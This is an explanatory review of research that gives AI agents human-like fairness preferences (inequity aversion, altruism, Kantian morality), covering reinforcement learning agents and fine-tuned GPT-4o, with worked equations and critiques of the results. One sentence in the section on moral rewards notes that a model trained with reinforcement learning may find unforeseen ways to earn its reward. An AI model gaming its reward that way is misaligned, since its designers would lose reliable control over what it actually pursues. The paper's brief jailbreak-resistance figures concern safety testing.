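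An agent with the Latino model as its goal would behave according to an average that may describe few of the Latino participants. If it used that model to predict a particular partner, it would also rely on an ethnic stereotype with very little predictive value. The agent could start with the group's reward function as a guess, but it should revise that guess quickly based on the partner's behavior, as Schwarting and colleagues did with individual drivers.

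## Giving the function to agents that learn by trial and error

Once a designer has a utility function, agents can learn from it by trial and error. After each round, the function turns everyone's payoffs into a utility for the agent, and the agent shifts towards the actions that gave it more utility. The learning method can be the same as for selfish agents, but the game changes because the outcomes now have different values to the agents.

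### A prisoner's dilemma with guilt and envy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so selfish players both defect and get 1 point each.

An inequity-averse player who defects against a cooperator is ahead by 5, which gives a utility of 5 − 5β. Cooperating gives 3, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if β is at least 0.4. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) gives the general threshold as (T − R)/(T − S), where T is the lone defector's payoff, S the lone cooperator's, and R what each gets when both cooperate. Nunnari and Pozzi's estimate of the average human β, 0.331, is below 0.4, and so is the top of its 95 percent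 interval, 0.396. The result is sensitive to the payoffs, though. If the lone defector got 4.4 instead of 5, a β of 0.32 would be enough.

However high β is, mutual defection remains an equilibrium. With α and β both at 0.6, a player has these utilities:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | −3 |
| Player defects | 2 | 1 |

The best choice is now to do whatever the other player does, and cooperating is worthwhile only if the other cooperates at least 80 percent of the time. If two learners start by choosing at random, defecting gives each of them 1.5 on average and cooperating gives 0. Both would learn to defect, although mutual cooperation would give each of them more. Envy causes much of this problem because it greatly lowers the utility of a player who cooperates alone. Without envy (α = 0), cooperating would be worthwhile if the other player cooperated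 at least 50 percent of the time.

Hashidate's formal result for inequity aversion also has some players cooperating with certainty when both have a β below the threshold. This must be a mistake, because defecting is better for such players whatever the other player does.

Under plain altruism, as in Hashidate's main model, a player adds a fraction of the other's payoff to their own. A player who cooperates with a defector loses 1 point and gives the other 4, so a fraction of 0.25 is enough to justify cooperating. A player who cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 points and gives the other 3, which requires a fraction of 0.67. Above 0.25, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. But a player with a fraction of 0.5 would cooperate with defectors and exploit cooperators, which is not what a designer wants.

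### Automata that bargain

De Jong and colleagues used a very simple learner for their 2008 agents, the continuous action learning automaton. Its only memory is a bell curve over the amount it might claim, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In each round, it tries two claims, the mean itself and a random draw x from the curve. It then compares their utilities, U(μ) and U(x), and updates the curve:

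μ ← μ + η · (U(x) − U(μ))/σ · (x − μ)/σ

σ ← σ + η · (U(x) − U(μ))/σ · [((x − μ)/σ)² − 1] − ηK(σ − σₘᵢₙ)

The learning rate η is 0.05, and K is 0.1. If σ falls below a minimum of 0.00001, the formulas divide by that minimum. The first line moves the mean towards x if x did better and away from it if x did worse. The second line widens the curve when a distant draw does well or a nearby one does badly, and narrows it in the opposite cases. Its last term gradually narrows the curve so that the automaton's choices converge.

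Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game has 100 to divide. Its mean claim is 50, σ is 5, and it draws a claim of 55. With a β of 0.3, keeping 50 is worth 50 and keeping 55 is worth 52, so the mean rises by 0.05 × 2/5 × 1 = 0.02. At this average rate, the proposer needs about 1,100 rounds to reach 72.7, the most a responder with an α of 0.6 will let it keep.

When the proposer claims 72.7, its utility is about 59. If it claims slightly more, the responder refuses and the utility drops to 0. The automaton is meant for smooth utility functions and fails at this jump. σ may be tiny by the time the mean reaches 72.7, and because the update divides by σ, the drop produces an enormous correction. With σ at 0.01, one refused draw a standard deviation above the mean would lower the mean by almost 300 points. De Jong and colleagues observed means of around minus a million.

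De Jong and colleagues therefore limited the term (U(x) − U(μ))/σ to between −1 and 1, so the same refused draw lowers the mean by only 0.05 points. A second problem arises when both of an automaton's claims fail. Both utilities are then 0, so the update changes nothing and the automaton is likely to fail again in the next round. To address this, they gave a failed draw a utility of μ − x whenever this was positive, which pushes the mean towards lower claims.

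The second repair builds in the designers' knowledge that a lower claim is safer in these games, which is unrelated to human fairness. It also makes the starting division important, because if someone refuses it, all the agents learn to ask for nothing. De Jong and colleagues started most runs with an equal split and the others with random divisions that everyone would accept.

De Jong and colleagues tested the agents in the n-player ultimatum game, where all but the last player take a share in turn, and in the Nash bargaining game, where everyone claims an amount at the same time and nobody gets anything if the claims add up to more than 100. They also let players refuse the result if it gave them a negative utility. Most experiments consisted of 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each, with α at 0.6 and β at 0.3 for every player.

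| Game | Players | Least a player accepts | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 2 | 27.3 | 72.3 / 27.7 |
| Ultimatum | 3 | 15.8 | 41 / 41 / 18 |
| Ultimatum | 4 | 11.1 | 29 / 29 / 29 / 13 |
| Ultimatum | 10 | 4.0 | 10.5 each, 6.7 for the last |
| Ultimatum | 100 | 0.4 | about 0.98 each, 2.2 for the last |
| Nash bargaining | 2 | 27.3 | 48.2 / 48.2 |
| Nash bargaining | 3 | 15.8 | 33.2 / 33.1 / 33.3 |
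| Nash bargaining | 10 | 4.0 | 9.8 each |

The two-player ultimatum game worked without the repairs, although the payoffs varied a lot between runs. In two-player Nash bargaining, every run kept a valid division throughout with the repairs, but none did without them. An equal split in that game already adds up to exactly 100, so the agents start at the limit. For 100 players, the designers also had to cut the learning rate to a tenth of the usual rate, at which only 81 percent of the ultimatum runs kept a valid division.

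In the three-player ultimatum game, the first player could have kept about 68 and left 16 for each of the others, but it didn't because the second player was learning too. Both raised their claims at the same pace until the third player began to refuse. After that, neither could claim more unless the other claimed less. De Jong and colleagues note that few people exploit others fully, so this makes the agents seem more human. But the first two players' equal shares of 41 come from two identical learners starting in the same place, not from the utility function. When the runs started from random divisions, the first player averaged 42 and the results varied more.

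Imprecise learning also helps the last player. With 100 players, the last was supposed to be in the weakest position but got more than twice as much as the others, because the others could only approximate their best claims and kept leaving something over.

### Did the agents play like people?

De Jong and colleagues concluded that their agents had learned to play the two-player ultimatum game in a "human" way, but the evidence for this is weak. They set α and β by hand, and counted an experiment as a success if every run found and kept a division that the model's own formula allows. This test can show that the agents learn what the utility function implies, but not that people would do the same.

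The agents offered about 28 percent of the money, while people offer about 40 percent. Using parameters estimated from human data would have widened this gap. With Nunnari and Pozzi's averages, β is still below 0.5 and the responder accepts offers as low as 24 percent, so the agents would have learned to offer about 24 percent. A human proposer who offers 27.7 percent earns more on average than with an even split only if at least 69 percent of responders accept.

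Because β was below 0.5, the proposer's guilt had no effect on this result. When the researchers removed the responder's option to refuse, the proposer kept everything. With β at 0.7, the proposer shared equally even though the responder couldn't refuse.

This jump at 0.5 suggests one explanation for human offers. If a little over half of proposers had a β above 0.5 and offered an even split, and the rest offered 27 percent, the average offer would be 40 percent. De Jong and colleagues gave all agents the same parameters to make the results easier to check, and expected very similar outcomes if each agent had its own. That seems unlikely if the β values fall on both sides of 0.5.

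Another reply is that real proposers don't know the other person's acceptance threshold and should offer more to be safe. How much more depends on how uncertain they are. Suppose a proposer with a β of 0.3 believes that thresholds follow a bell curve centered on 27.3 with a standard deviation of 6. An accepted offer of s is worth 70 − 0.4s to the proposer. That value multiplied by the chance of acceptance is highest at an offer of about 40, which is the human average.

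So moderate uncertainty is enough to explain the size of human offers. But only about 2 percent of responders would refuse in this example, compared with 16 percent in experiments. Some human proposers must be less cautious than the proposer in this example, or worse at guessing what others will accept.

The automata could ignore such uncertainty because each one faced the same responder for thousands of rounds and could find its threshold by testing. People in these experiments usually meet a stranger once. A fairer comparison would give the automaton a responder with a new threshold in every round, and the automaton would then probably learn to offer more. De Jong and Tuyls say that the designer of agents that bargain with real people has to estimate people's α and β first.

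### Punishing and withdrawing

The 2008 agents could only accept or refuse. De Jong and Tuyls later turned the approach into a template for other social dilemmas. An agent built on it asks three questions:

1. Is this outcome fair to me?
2. Am I willing to pay to punish a particular agent?
3. Do I want to deal with that agent again?

The agent counts itself as exploited if its utility is lower than what it would have got by staying out of the interaction. The designer supplies the utility function and decides how punishment and withdrawal work.

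De Jong and Tuyls had open systems in mind, where some agents belong to other people and may ignore a central rule. Punishment and withdrawal don't require those agents' consent. If these measures lower the reward for exploiting others enough, even a purely selfish agent does better by cooperating.

They tested this with 50 to 500 agents in a network where most agents had few neighbours and a few had many. Pairs of neighbours played a public goods game with 10 points each and a multiplier of 1.5, so contributors lost a quarter of a point for each point they put in. One third of the agents always contributed everything and punished those who gave less. Another third started by contributing nothing, and the rest started at around 7 points. The last two groups adjusted their contributions with the same kind of automaton as before.

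If agents always punished a partner who gave less, an agent that tried contributing 3 points instead of 2 would lose the same amount to punishment and put more into the pool, so it would not learn to give more. De Jong and Tuyls therefore made the probability of punishment a tenth of the difference in payoffs, with a penalty of 3 points. Contributing an extra point then lowers an agent's payoff by 0.25 points but reduces its expected penalty by 0.3, which leaves it slightly better off.

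With punishment alone, the average contribution was about 9 points, and roughly three-quarters of neighbouring pairs settled on similar contributions. When agents could also drop a partner who gave less and connect to one of that partner's neighbours, contributions rose further and nearly all pairs gave similar amounts, although agents used this option in less than 1 percent of games. In populations without the agents that always gave everything, contributions settled at 7, the highest starting contribution.

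These results support the idea that a few generous, punishing agents can shift a population. They provide little evidence about fitted utility functions, because the agents didn't use one. Each agent's utility was its own payoff minus its partner's, which, taken literally, describes someone who enjoys being ahead. De Jong and Tuyls derived from inequity aversion that agents should punish partners who contribute less, and kept only the part of inequity aversion needed for that result.

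The case for open systems is also partly untested. The initially selfish agents ran the designers' own learning algorithm, which responds to penalties in small, predictable steps. An agent built by someone else might punish back, or pretend to have earned less than it did. The agents that punished followed a fixed rule, so they couldn't learn to save their own payoff by leaving punishment to others, as a selfish agent would. De Jong and Tuyls say the approach won't work in every dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, players can't punish each other, and inequity aversion doesn't explain how people play.

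### Inequity aversion in deep reinforcement learning

A bell curve can represent a claim of 72 points, but not a plan to walk to a river and clean it. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave Fehr and Schmidt's function to agents controlled by neural networks. The agents saw a small image of their surroundings and learned to move around. Researchers still use this method as a baseline.

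In such games, agents earn rewards at different moments. If one agent picks an apple now and another picks one two steps later, a comparison at any single step would find inequality where there is hardly any. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared smoothed rewards. Each agent j has a running total

eⱼ(t) = d · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

where rⱼ(t) is its reward at step t and d, below 1, determines how quickly old rewards fade. Agent i then learns from

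uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(n − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0).

Five agents played each of two games, in which an apple is worth 1 point. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone keeps a nearby river clean, and cleaning earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. In both games, any agent can fine another, in which case the target loses 50 points and the agent imposing the fine loses 1. Selfish learners did badly in both games.

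Guilt worked well in Cleanup. When all five agents had it, two of them cleaned regularly and the group collected many more apples. Envy didn't help, because fining someone doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while envy had a large effect even when just one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined the ones that took too much, and they learned to hold back. But the fines used up a large part of what the group gained.

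Hughes and colleagues think the function helps because it gives agents an early warning. The damage from picking too many apples comes much later, and learning algorithms are poor at connecting an action with a distant consequence. The guilt and envy terms change an agent's reward immediately. When the researchers delayed these terms to test their explanation, the benefit disappeared. So the function helped these agents partly by making up for a weakness in how they learn. This is useful to an engineer, but it has little to do with whether the function describes people accurately.

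Hughes and colleagues tried many parameter values and got the strongest results with an envy weight (α) of 5 and a guilt weight (β) of 0.05. The envy weight was more than ten times the human average, and the guilt weight was less than a sixth of the human average.

Smoothing complicates this comparison. An agent that gets one apple more than the others is penalized at every step until the difference fades. If d is 0.9, the penalties add up to ten times β, so a β of 0.05 has the same total effect as 0.5 would in a single-round game. But smoothing multiplies both weights by the same factor, so it can't explain why α is 100 times as large as β here, when the human averages differ by a factor of less than 1.5.

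Hughes and colleagues made a rough comparison with people. They built small games in which an agent could press a button to give apples to another agent or take them away. Selfish agents never pressed it. Guilty agents gave apples even when that left them with fewer, and envious agents took apples from an agent that had more, without gaining anything themselves. Some people behave like this in experiments, but the researchers didn't try to match the amounts people give.

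They also found that selfish agents could easily exploit guilty ones, so guilt led to cooperation only when most of the group had it. A designer who runs every agent can ensure this, but needing a guilty majority is a serious weakness in an open system. The function also treats every gap the same way, even when agents have unequal opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) addresses this problem for games in which agents are in unequal positions, and compares its approach with inequity aversion and social value orientation.

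### Adding altruism

Inequity aversion gives an agent no reason to help someone who already has more, even if helping would barely reduce its own reward. Wei and colleagues expected agents to cooperate more if they cared about both others' rewards and equality. They gave their agents the CES function and applied it to the rewards that followed each action in an episode, rather than the rewards collected so far. An agent that cleans therefore gets credit for apples that grow later.

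They trained pairs of agents in Cleanup, with a 50 percent chance that any attempt to clean would fail. Both CES agents learned to clean in nine of ten training runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse agents and none for selfish agents. The CES pair collected a combined 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.14 for the inequity-averse pair, 0.12 for the selfish pair, and 0.18 for a pair in which both agents received the average reward. In Harvest, the scores were 0.72 for CES, 0.43 for inequity-averse agents, and 0.49 for selfish agents, but these came from a single random seed.

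Wei and colleagues then varied how much weight agents put on their own reward and, separately, how strongly they disliked inequality. More altruism led to more cleaning. A stronger dislike of inequality left total cleaning about the same but divided the work and the apples more evenly. When agents put almost no weight on their own reward, equality fell sharply. In Harvest, altruism kept the agents from picking the orchard bare, while the dislike of inequality made little difference because their rewards were fairly equal anyway.

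To get these results, the researchers searched for the parameter values that worked best. These put a weight of 0.3 on the agent's own reward, so the other agent's reward counted more than twice as much. Economists developed the formula to describe people, but almost nobody fits these values. The people to whom Andreoni and Miller fitted the same form put more weight on themselves than on the other player. Wei and colleagues also report that their agents tended not to punish free riders. The main results come from pairs in which both agents had the same preferences, so they don't show how such an agent would do with a selfish partner.

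### Taking the weight from people

All these designers took the form of the function from research on humans and chose the numbers themselves. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to get the weight on guilt from human data too. They used an existing experiment in which 40 people chose between a safe payoff and a 50-50 lottery, sometimes only for themselves and sometimes also for a partner. Participants regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad result lowered someone's happiness when that person had made the choice than when the partner had. They used the difference, 1.118, as the weight.

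They then trained two agents to make similar choices. When an agent chose the lottery and its partner got less than the lottery's average payoff, the agent lost 1.118 times the shortfall.

| Weight on guilt | How often agents chose the safe option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | 45.9% |
| Humans choosing for two | 48.4% |

The estimate is too imprecise to confirm that the match is as close as it looks. Its standard error is 7.39, so a 95 percent interval runs from about −13 to 16 and includes values that would mean people enjoy their partner's bad luck. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate isn't statistically significant and treat it as a starting value.

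A more basic problem is that the estimate is in points of happiness per bad outcome, while the agents need a weight per unit of money the partner lost. The experiment gives no way to convert one to the other. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same answers would have given a weight of 0.11, and the agents would probably have chosen the safe option about as rarely as the selfish ones. The match is also only on a single average, from one training run of each version of the agents. To test whether the agents take a partner's losses into account as people do, Mehta and Shah would have to check whether agents and people choose the safe option for the same lotteries.

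One could estimate the weight directly by fitting it to the participants' choices, which are in the same data, and then test whether the agents predict the choices of people left out of the fit.

### When agents can't see each other's rewards

Hughes and colleagues let every agent see the smoothed rewards of all the others, and De Jong and Tuyls also assumed that agents know what others receive. A designer can provide this information in a simulation, but cars from different manufacturers have no reason to share it.

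In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) have each agent estimate other agents' rewards. An agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same prediction to what it sees another agent do. It uses these estimates in an ordinary social preference, such as inequity aversion.

The researchers tested this in Cleanup, Harvest, and a game called Escape Room, where some agents must pull a lever to their own detriment so that others can leave. In all three, their best agents did better than selfish ones. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that relied on estimates produced more than those that saw the true rewards, and their worst-off agent got more than twice as much. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards produced the most, but nearly all the extra went to one agent.

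In other settings too, the most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing. A designer who looked only at the group's total would miss this. Mohamed and colleagues therefore also gave agents a record of who had done well in earlier episodes. In Escape Room, the agents then shared the job of pulling the lever, much as the load-balancing agents of 2001 took turns using the fast processor.

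An inequity-averse agent also needs more than an accurate estimate of another agent's average reward. Suppose one agent gets 1 point and another gets either 0 or 2 with equal probability. If the first agent can't see the other's reward, it will estimate 1 and find no inequality, even though their rewards always differ by 1 point.

The method is most convincing when all agents want the same things, as they did in the main experiments. If they don't, an agent judges another's situation by its own preferences. This would be a serious limitation for agents that deal with people. For example, a delivery robot rewarded for arriving on time has no experience that would teach it how annoying it is for a person to wait behind a robot on a narrow pavement.

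## Giving the function to language-model agents

An agent that learns by trial and error starts without habits, so its behaviour comes from its utility function, its learning method and the game. A language model has already learned from human writing, and its developers have trained it further to be helpful, so it will play a bargaining game in a particular way before anyone gives it a utility function. The designer has to measure that tendency first, since one model may need to become more generous and another less so.

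### GPT-4o in the Tilburg games

Lu and colleagues gave the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the 18 games that Van Leeuwen and Alger had used with people in Tilburg. The model stated what it would do in each role and guessed what others would do. It played each game 50 times, with no memory of the other games, for imaginary points worth 50 cents each. Lu and colleagues also tested o3-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason through problems before answering.

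| Choice | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates first | 30% | 97% | 1% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: returns cooperation | 31% | 98% | 1% |
| Trust game: invests | 44% | 97% | 0% |
| Trust game: shares | 33% | 95% | 0% |
| Ultimatum game: offers an even split | 51% | 96% | 2% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an uneven split | 91% | 92% | 100% |

GPT-4o cooperated far more than people did, and its choices barely changed with the payoffs. In the trust game, between 18 and 51 percent of people shared, depending on what sharing cost them, while GPT-4o shared between 86 and 100 percent of the time. It predicted that only 64 percent of others would share.

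Lu and colleagues then fitted Van Leeuwen and Alger's utility function to these answers. They estimated α at 0.035 (0.16 for people), β at 0.61 (0.24), κ at 0.05 (0.10) and noise at 1.77 (7.19). Taken literally, the estimates for GPT-4o imply a great deal of guilt (β) and almost no envy (α).

These numbers are less informative than they look. Without the Kantian term, a β of 0.56 is enough to produce even the most demanding generous choice in the 18 games. GPT-4o was generous nearly everywhere, so any higher β would fit its choices about equally well. The low α is also a poor guide to refusals. GPT-4o refused the harshest offer, an 85–15 split of points, 46 percent of the time, while people, whose α is higher, refused it 19 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues treat the estimates as a summary of behaviour, not as the model's real preferences.

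GPT-4o's instructions also told it to choose whatever it thought would maximise its points. A second player that takes 50 points when 90 are available is either ignoring that instruction or failing to work out what it implies. Answers were limited to 20 characters, which left no room for reasoning. Some of the guilt estimated in the fit may therefore be a habit of picking whichever option looks cooperative. The results for o3-mini are consistent with this explanation, although the two models also differ in other ways.

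The wording of the instructions mattered too. Lu and colleagues had rewritten them for the model, and when they used the text that the human participants had read, GPT-4o's rate of cooperating with someone who had already defected rose from 2 to 95 percent. The model's choices under the two wordings would need very different utility functions, although Lu and colleagues call the results robust. The trust-game prompt in their appendix also contradicts itself. Its rules first give player B no choice if A goes left, but in the payoffs listed next, B chooses only after A has gone left.

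### Describing the preferences in a prompt

The easiest way to change a language model's behavior is to tell it what goal to pursue. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a purely self-interested participant and earn as many points as possible for itself. It still almost always returned cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and shared 97 percent of the time in the trust game. The main change was that it cooperated only 66 percent of the time when it moved first.

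In another version, the researchers told the agent to weigh its own points against whether its action would lead to good outcomes if the other player did the same. The agent still cooperated almost always, but it now refused every 85 to 15 offer.

Neither prompt contained a formula or a weight. Lu and colleagues accept that a more detailed prompt might produce the right behaviour, but they regard this as hard-coding rules rather than giving the model preferences. A designer may not care about the difference if the agent behaves as intended. A fairer test of prompting would state the utility function and let the model work through the calculation.

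### Training on calculated answers

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples, which changes its internal parameters. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o into two agents, one self-interested and one moral, using 400 examples for each. Each example gave a sequential prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, followed by an answer that worked through the utility function and ended with the best plan. A computer calculated the answers, so no human choices were involved.

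In one example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 34 and the defector gets 90. The agent assumes that 33 percent of people cooperate when moving first, 28 percent cooperate after the other player cooperates, and 11 percent cooperate after the other player defects.

The self-interested agent never cooperates when it moves second, because defecting gives it 90 rather than 81 if the first player cooperated, and 38 rather than 34 if the first player defected. When it moves first, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2, and defecting has one of 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7. Its best plan is therefore to cooperate when it moves first and defect when it moves second.

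The moral agent has a κ of 0.5, so it averages its expected payoff with the payoff it would get if both players followed its plan. The self-interested plan gives 51.2 and 62, which average 56.6. Returning cooperation instead gives 49.7 and 81, which average 65.3, so the moral agent should do that.

For four-fifths of the examples, Lu and colleagues picked payoffs for which other motives, such as altruism or inequity aversion, would lead to a different plan. This makes each example more instructive, but the examples are therefore not typical prisoner's dilemmas.

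### How the trained agents played

The two agents then played the same 18 games, and Lu and colleagues fitted the utility function to their choices.

| | α | β | κ | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 7.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.77 |
| Self-interested agent | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 4.53 |
| Moral agent | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 2.41 |

The training answers were based on α and β values of zero for both agents, with κ set to zero for the self-interested agent and 0.5 for the moral one. The moral agent's κ came fairly close to 0.5, but the agent kept most of GPT-4o's apparent guilt.

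Some evidence suggests that the moral agent learned more than general niceness. In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 45, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator gets 10. A Kantian player who doesn't know which role they will have prefers an even chance of 90 or 10, worth 50 on average, to a certain 45. The moral agent returned cooperation only 32 percent of the time in this game, but always did so in the other five. However, its utility function also narrowly favours defecting in one of those five.

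The self-interested agent never cooperated when moving second in the prisoner's dilemma, as intended. It always cooperated when moving first, although this is the best choice in only one of the six games under the beliefs used in training. Lu and colleagues suggest that its training included too many examples in which cooperating first was right. In the trust game, it shared 77 percent of the time when keeping the points yielded 90 and 33 percent when keeping them yielded 80, whereas both self-interest and guilt should make sharing less common when keeping yields more.

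The ultimatum game tested whether the agents could apply their utility functions to a game they had not trained on. An agent without envy should accept 15 points from an 85 to 15 split, because refusing gives it only 10. The self-interested agent refused this split every time and the moral agent refused it 98 percent of the time, so both scored lower on their own utility functions than the untrained GPT-4o did.

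The self-interested agent's β is almost the same as people's, and its fitted parameters are closer to theirs than GPT-4o's are. Yet it cooperated first in every prisoner's dilemma, compared with 30 percent of people, and accepted only 56 percent of uneven splits, while people accepted 91 percent. Similar parameters don't guarantee similar behaviour, so a designer also needs to compare the agent's choices with people's.

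Lu and colleagues also tested agents without cues about their identity and found only small differences in how well the agents' choices matched their beliefs. But the choices changed considerably. The self-interested agent's sharing rate in the trust game dropped from 55 to 9 percent, and the moral agent accepted 86 percent of uneven splits, up from 49 percent.

### Cars, prices and safety tests

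Lu and colleagues next tested the agents on problems unlike the training games. The first, from a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, involves a self-driving car that must kill either its passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. GPT-4o and both trained agents always answered that saving the pedestrians was more moral, as did about three-quarters of people. Their answers differed more when they rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to buy a car that saves the most lives.

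| Passengers | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself and a family member | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Oneself and a coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the self-interested agent's drop from 88 to 20 as self-interest responding to higher personal stakes. But in both cases the buyer is in the car and dies if the car swerves. A purely self-interested buyer would want a car that protects its passengers, whoever else is on board, but the agent rated its chance of buying such a car at 0 with a family member and 1 with a coworker. The agent's concern for family can't have come from the utility function, which has no term for it.

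In the second problem, two agents set prices for competing products that cost 1 dollar to make. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, firm i sells

100·exp(8 − 4pᵢ) / (exp(8 − 4p₁) + exp(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

units. In a single round, the equilibrium price is 1.47 dollars, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.93. The agents played three runs of 300 rounds under each of two prompts. One warned them not to undermine profitability. The other encouraged them to try aggressive strategies and reminded them that a lower price sells more. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds.

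| Pair of agents | Prompt about protecting profit | Prompt about exploring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $1.84 | $1.53 |
| Self-interested | $1.73 | $1.48 |
| Moral | $1.64 | $1.44 |

The moral agents charged the least, and Lu and colleagues consider this consistent with Kantian preferences. But the function the agents were trained on implies that they should charge more than selfish ones. A Kantian firm considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price, and those earnings are highest at the monopoly price. With κ at 0.5, two such firms would settle at about $1.71 in a single round, while two selfish firms would settle at $1.47. The function doesn't include customers, so although the low prices may be good for them, something else must have caused those prices, perhaps the model's existing associations with phrases in the training prompts such as "the right thing to do".

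Finally, Lu and colleagues ran standard safety tests on one of the two agents, but they don't say which. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety rules, rose from 0.22 for GPT-4o to 0.84 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model also answered slightly more harmless questions that sound dangerous (96 percent, up from 92), and its factual accuracy stayed about the same. It is unclear why fine-tuning on 400 prisoner's dilemmas would protect a model against jailbreaks. A useful control would be a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 400 unrelated calculations.

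### How much of this comes from people

Research on people supplied the form of the moral agent's utility function but not its parameters. The function's κ of 0.5 is five times the estimate for the Tilburg participants, and it gives no weight to the envy and guilt estimated for them. The only numbers in the training data that come from people are the beliefs of 33, 28 and 11 percent, which are the participants' average guesses of how often others would cooperate. Lu and colleagues describe them as the actual cooperation rates, which were 30, 31 and 6 percent.

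The choice of κ makes a large difference. With α and β at zero and the same beliefs, returning cooperation is part of the best plan in four of the six prisoner's dilemmas when κ is 0.5, but in only one when κ is 0.10, the human value.

The experiment therefore shows that a designer can shift a language model towards a chosen utility function with a small set of calculated examples. It doesn't show what an agent with a fitted human function would do. Lu and colleagues could find out by replacing the parameters with the fitted human ones and repeating the training. They would also have to decide how to handle noise in human choices, because their examples always give the single best plan. An agent trained that way on the pooled human parameters would always share in some trust games and never in others, whereas people are divided in all of them. To represent people more faithfully, the designer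 could draw the training answers from the logit probabilities, or train a separate agent for each type of person.

### Human choices and moral rewards

Another option is to skip the utility function and train a model on the choices people made. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on a large collection of human behaviour from many kinds of experiments. Lu and colleagues point out that Centaur imitates people, while their own agents are meant to follow an explicit set of preferences.

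Imitation can pick up habits that no formula includes, which helps an agent predict people. Using imitation to set the agent's own goal is riskier, because a designer has no β or κ to inspect or correct. Attempts to imitate people can also fail. Yuan Gao and colleagues tested language models on a simple game in which players ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and earn a bonus for asking for exactly one less than their opponent. Neither advanced prompts nor light fine-tuning produced human-like play that carried over to other settings.

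Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, rewarding a language model for moral choices in games. The designer doesn't have to calculate the best answer in advance, which helps in long interactions where nobody can. But the model may find unforeseen ways to earn the reward, and the designer again chooses the moral rule behind it. A fitted human utility function could serve as the reward, much as it does for agents that learn by trial and error.

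### Separating preferences from errors in newer models

GPT-4o is an old model, and its generosity isn't typical of all language models, as the contrast with o3-mini shows. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports such differences across providers and generations of models. A designer should therefore repeat the measurement for each new model.

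Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, measured three newer ones: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They also addressed the problem that clouds the GPT-4o results, which is that a model may give little because it doesn't care about others or because it fails to think ahead. Apart from a constant factor, their utility function is

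U = m·[(1 − a)·X + a·Y] − q·|X − Y| + v·E,

where X and Y are the total payoffs of the model and its partner, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and v are for money, equality and the environment, with m + |q| + v = 1, and a is the partner's share of the weight on money.

A second set of parameters describes errors. The model may look only one round ahead (with probability ω), choose completely at random (with probability ε), undervalue later rounds, or tend to repeat its last action. With 11 possible actions in each round, the probability of any one of them is

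(1 − ε)·[(1 − ω)·P(full) + ω·P(one)] + ε/11,

where P(full) and P(one) are logit probabilities for a player who considers all the remaining rounds and one who considers only the current round.

The language models played three social dilemmas: a public goods game, a game in which players risk a loss if they contribute too little, and a game in which they can exhaust a shared resource. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and the prompt included the rule that the scripted partner followed. Abels and colleagues used 500 versions of each game and repeated 100 of them ten times, which helps separate random variation from stable preferences. They estimated both sets of parameters together.

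Without instructions about what to value, all three models put almost no weight on their partner's payoff or on equality. Their partners still often did well in two of the games, because avoiding a shared loss or preserving the resource also raised the models' own payoffs. Counting cooperative acts would therefore have overstated the models' altruism.

The same models looked far kinder in 15 preference tests, where they valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own. The tests, ten established and five designed by Abels and colleagues, consisted of one-off choices about dividing money or helping the environment. When Abels and colleagues used these answers to predict the last round of each game, they consistently underestimated how much the models would take for themselves. Poor planning can't explain this, since nothing comes after the last round. A designer who relied on such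 tests would expect the models to bargain much more generously than they did.

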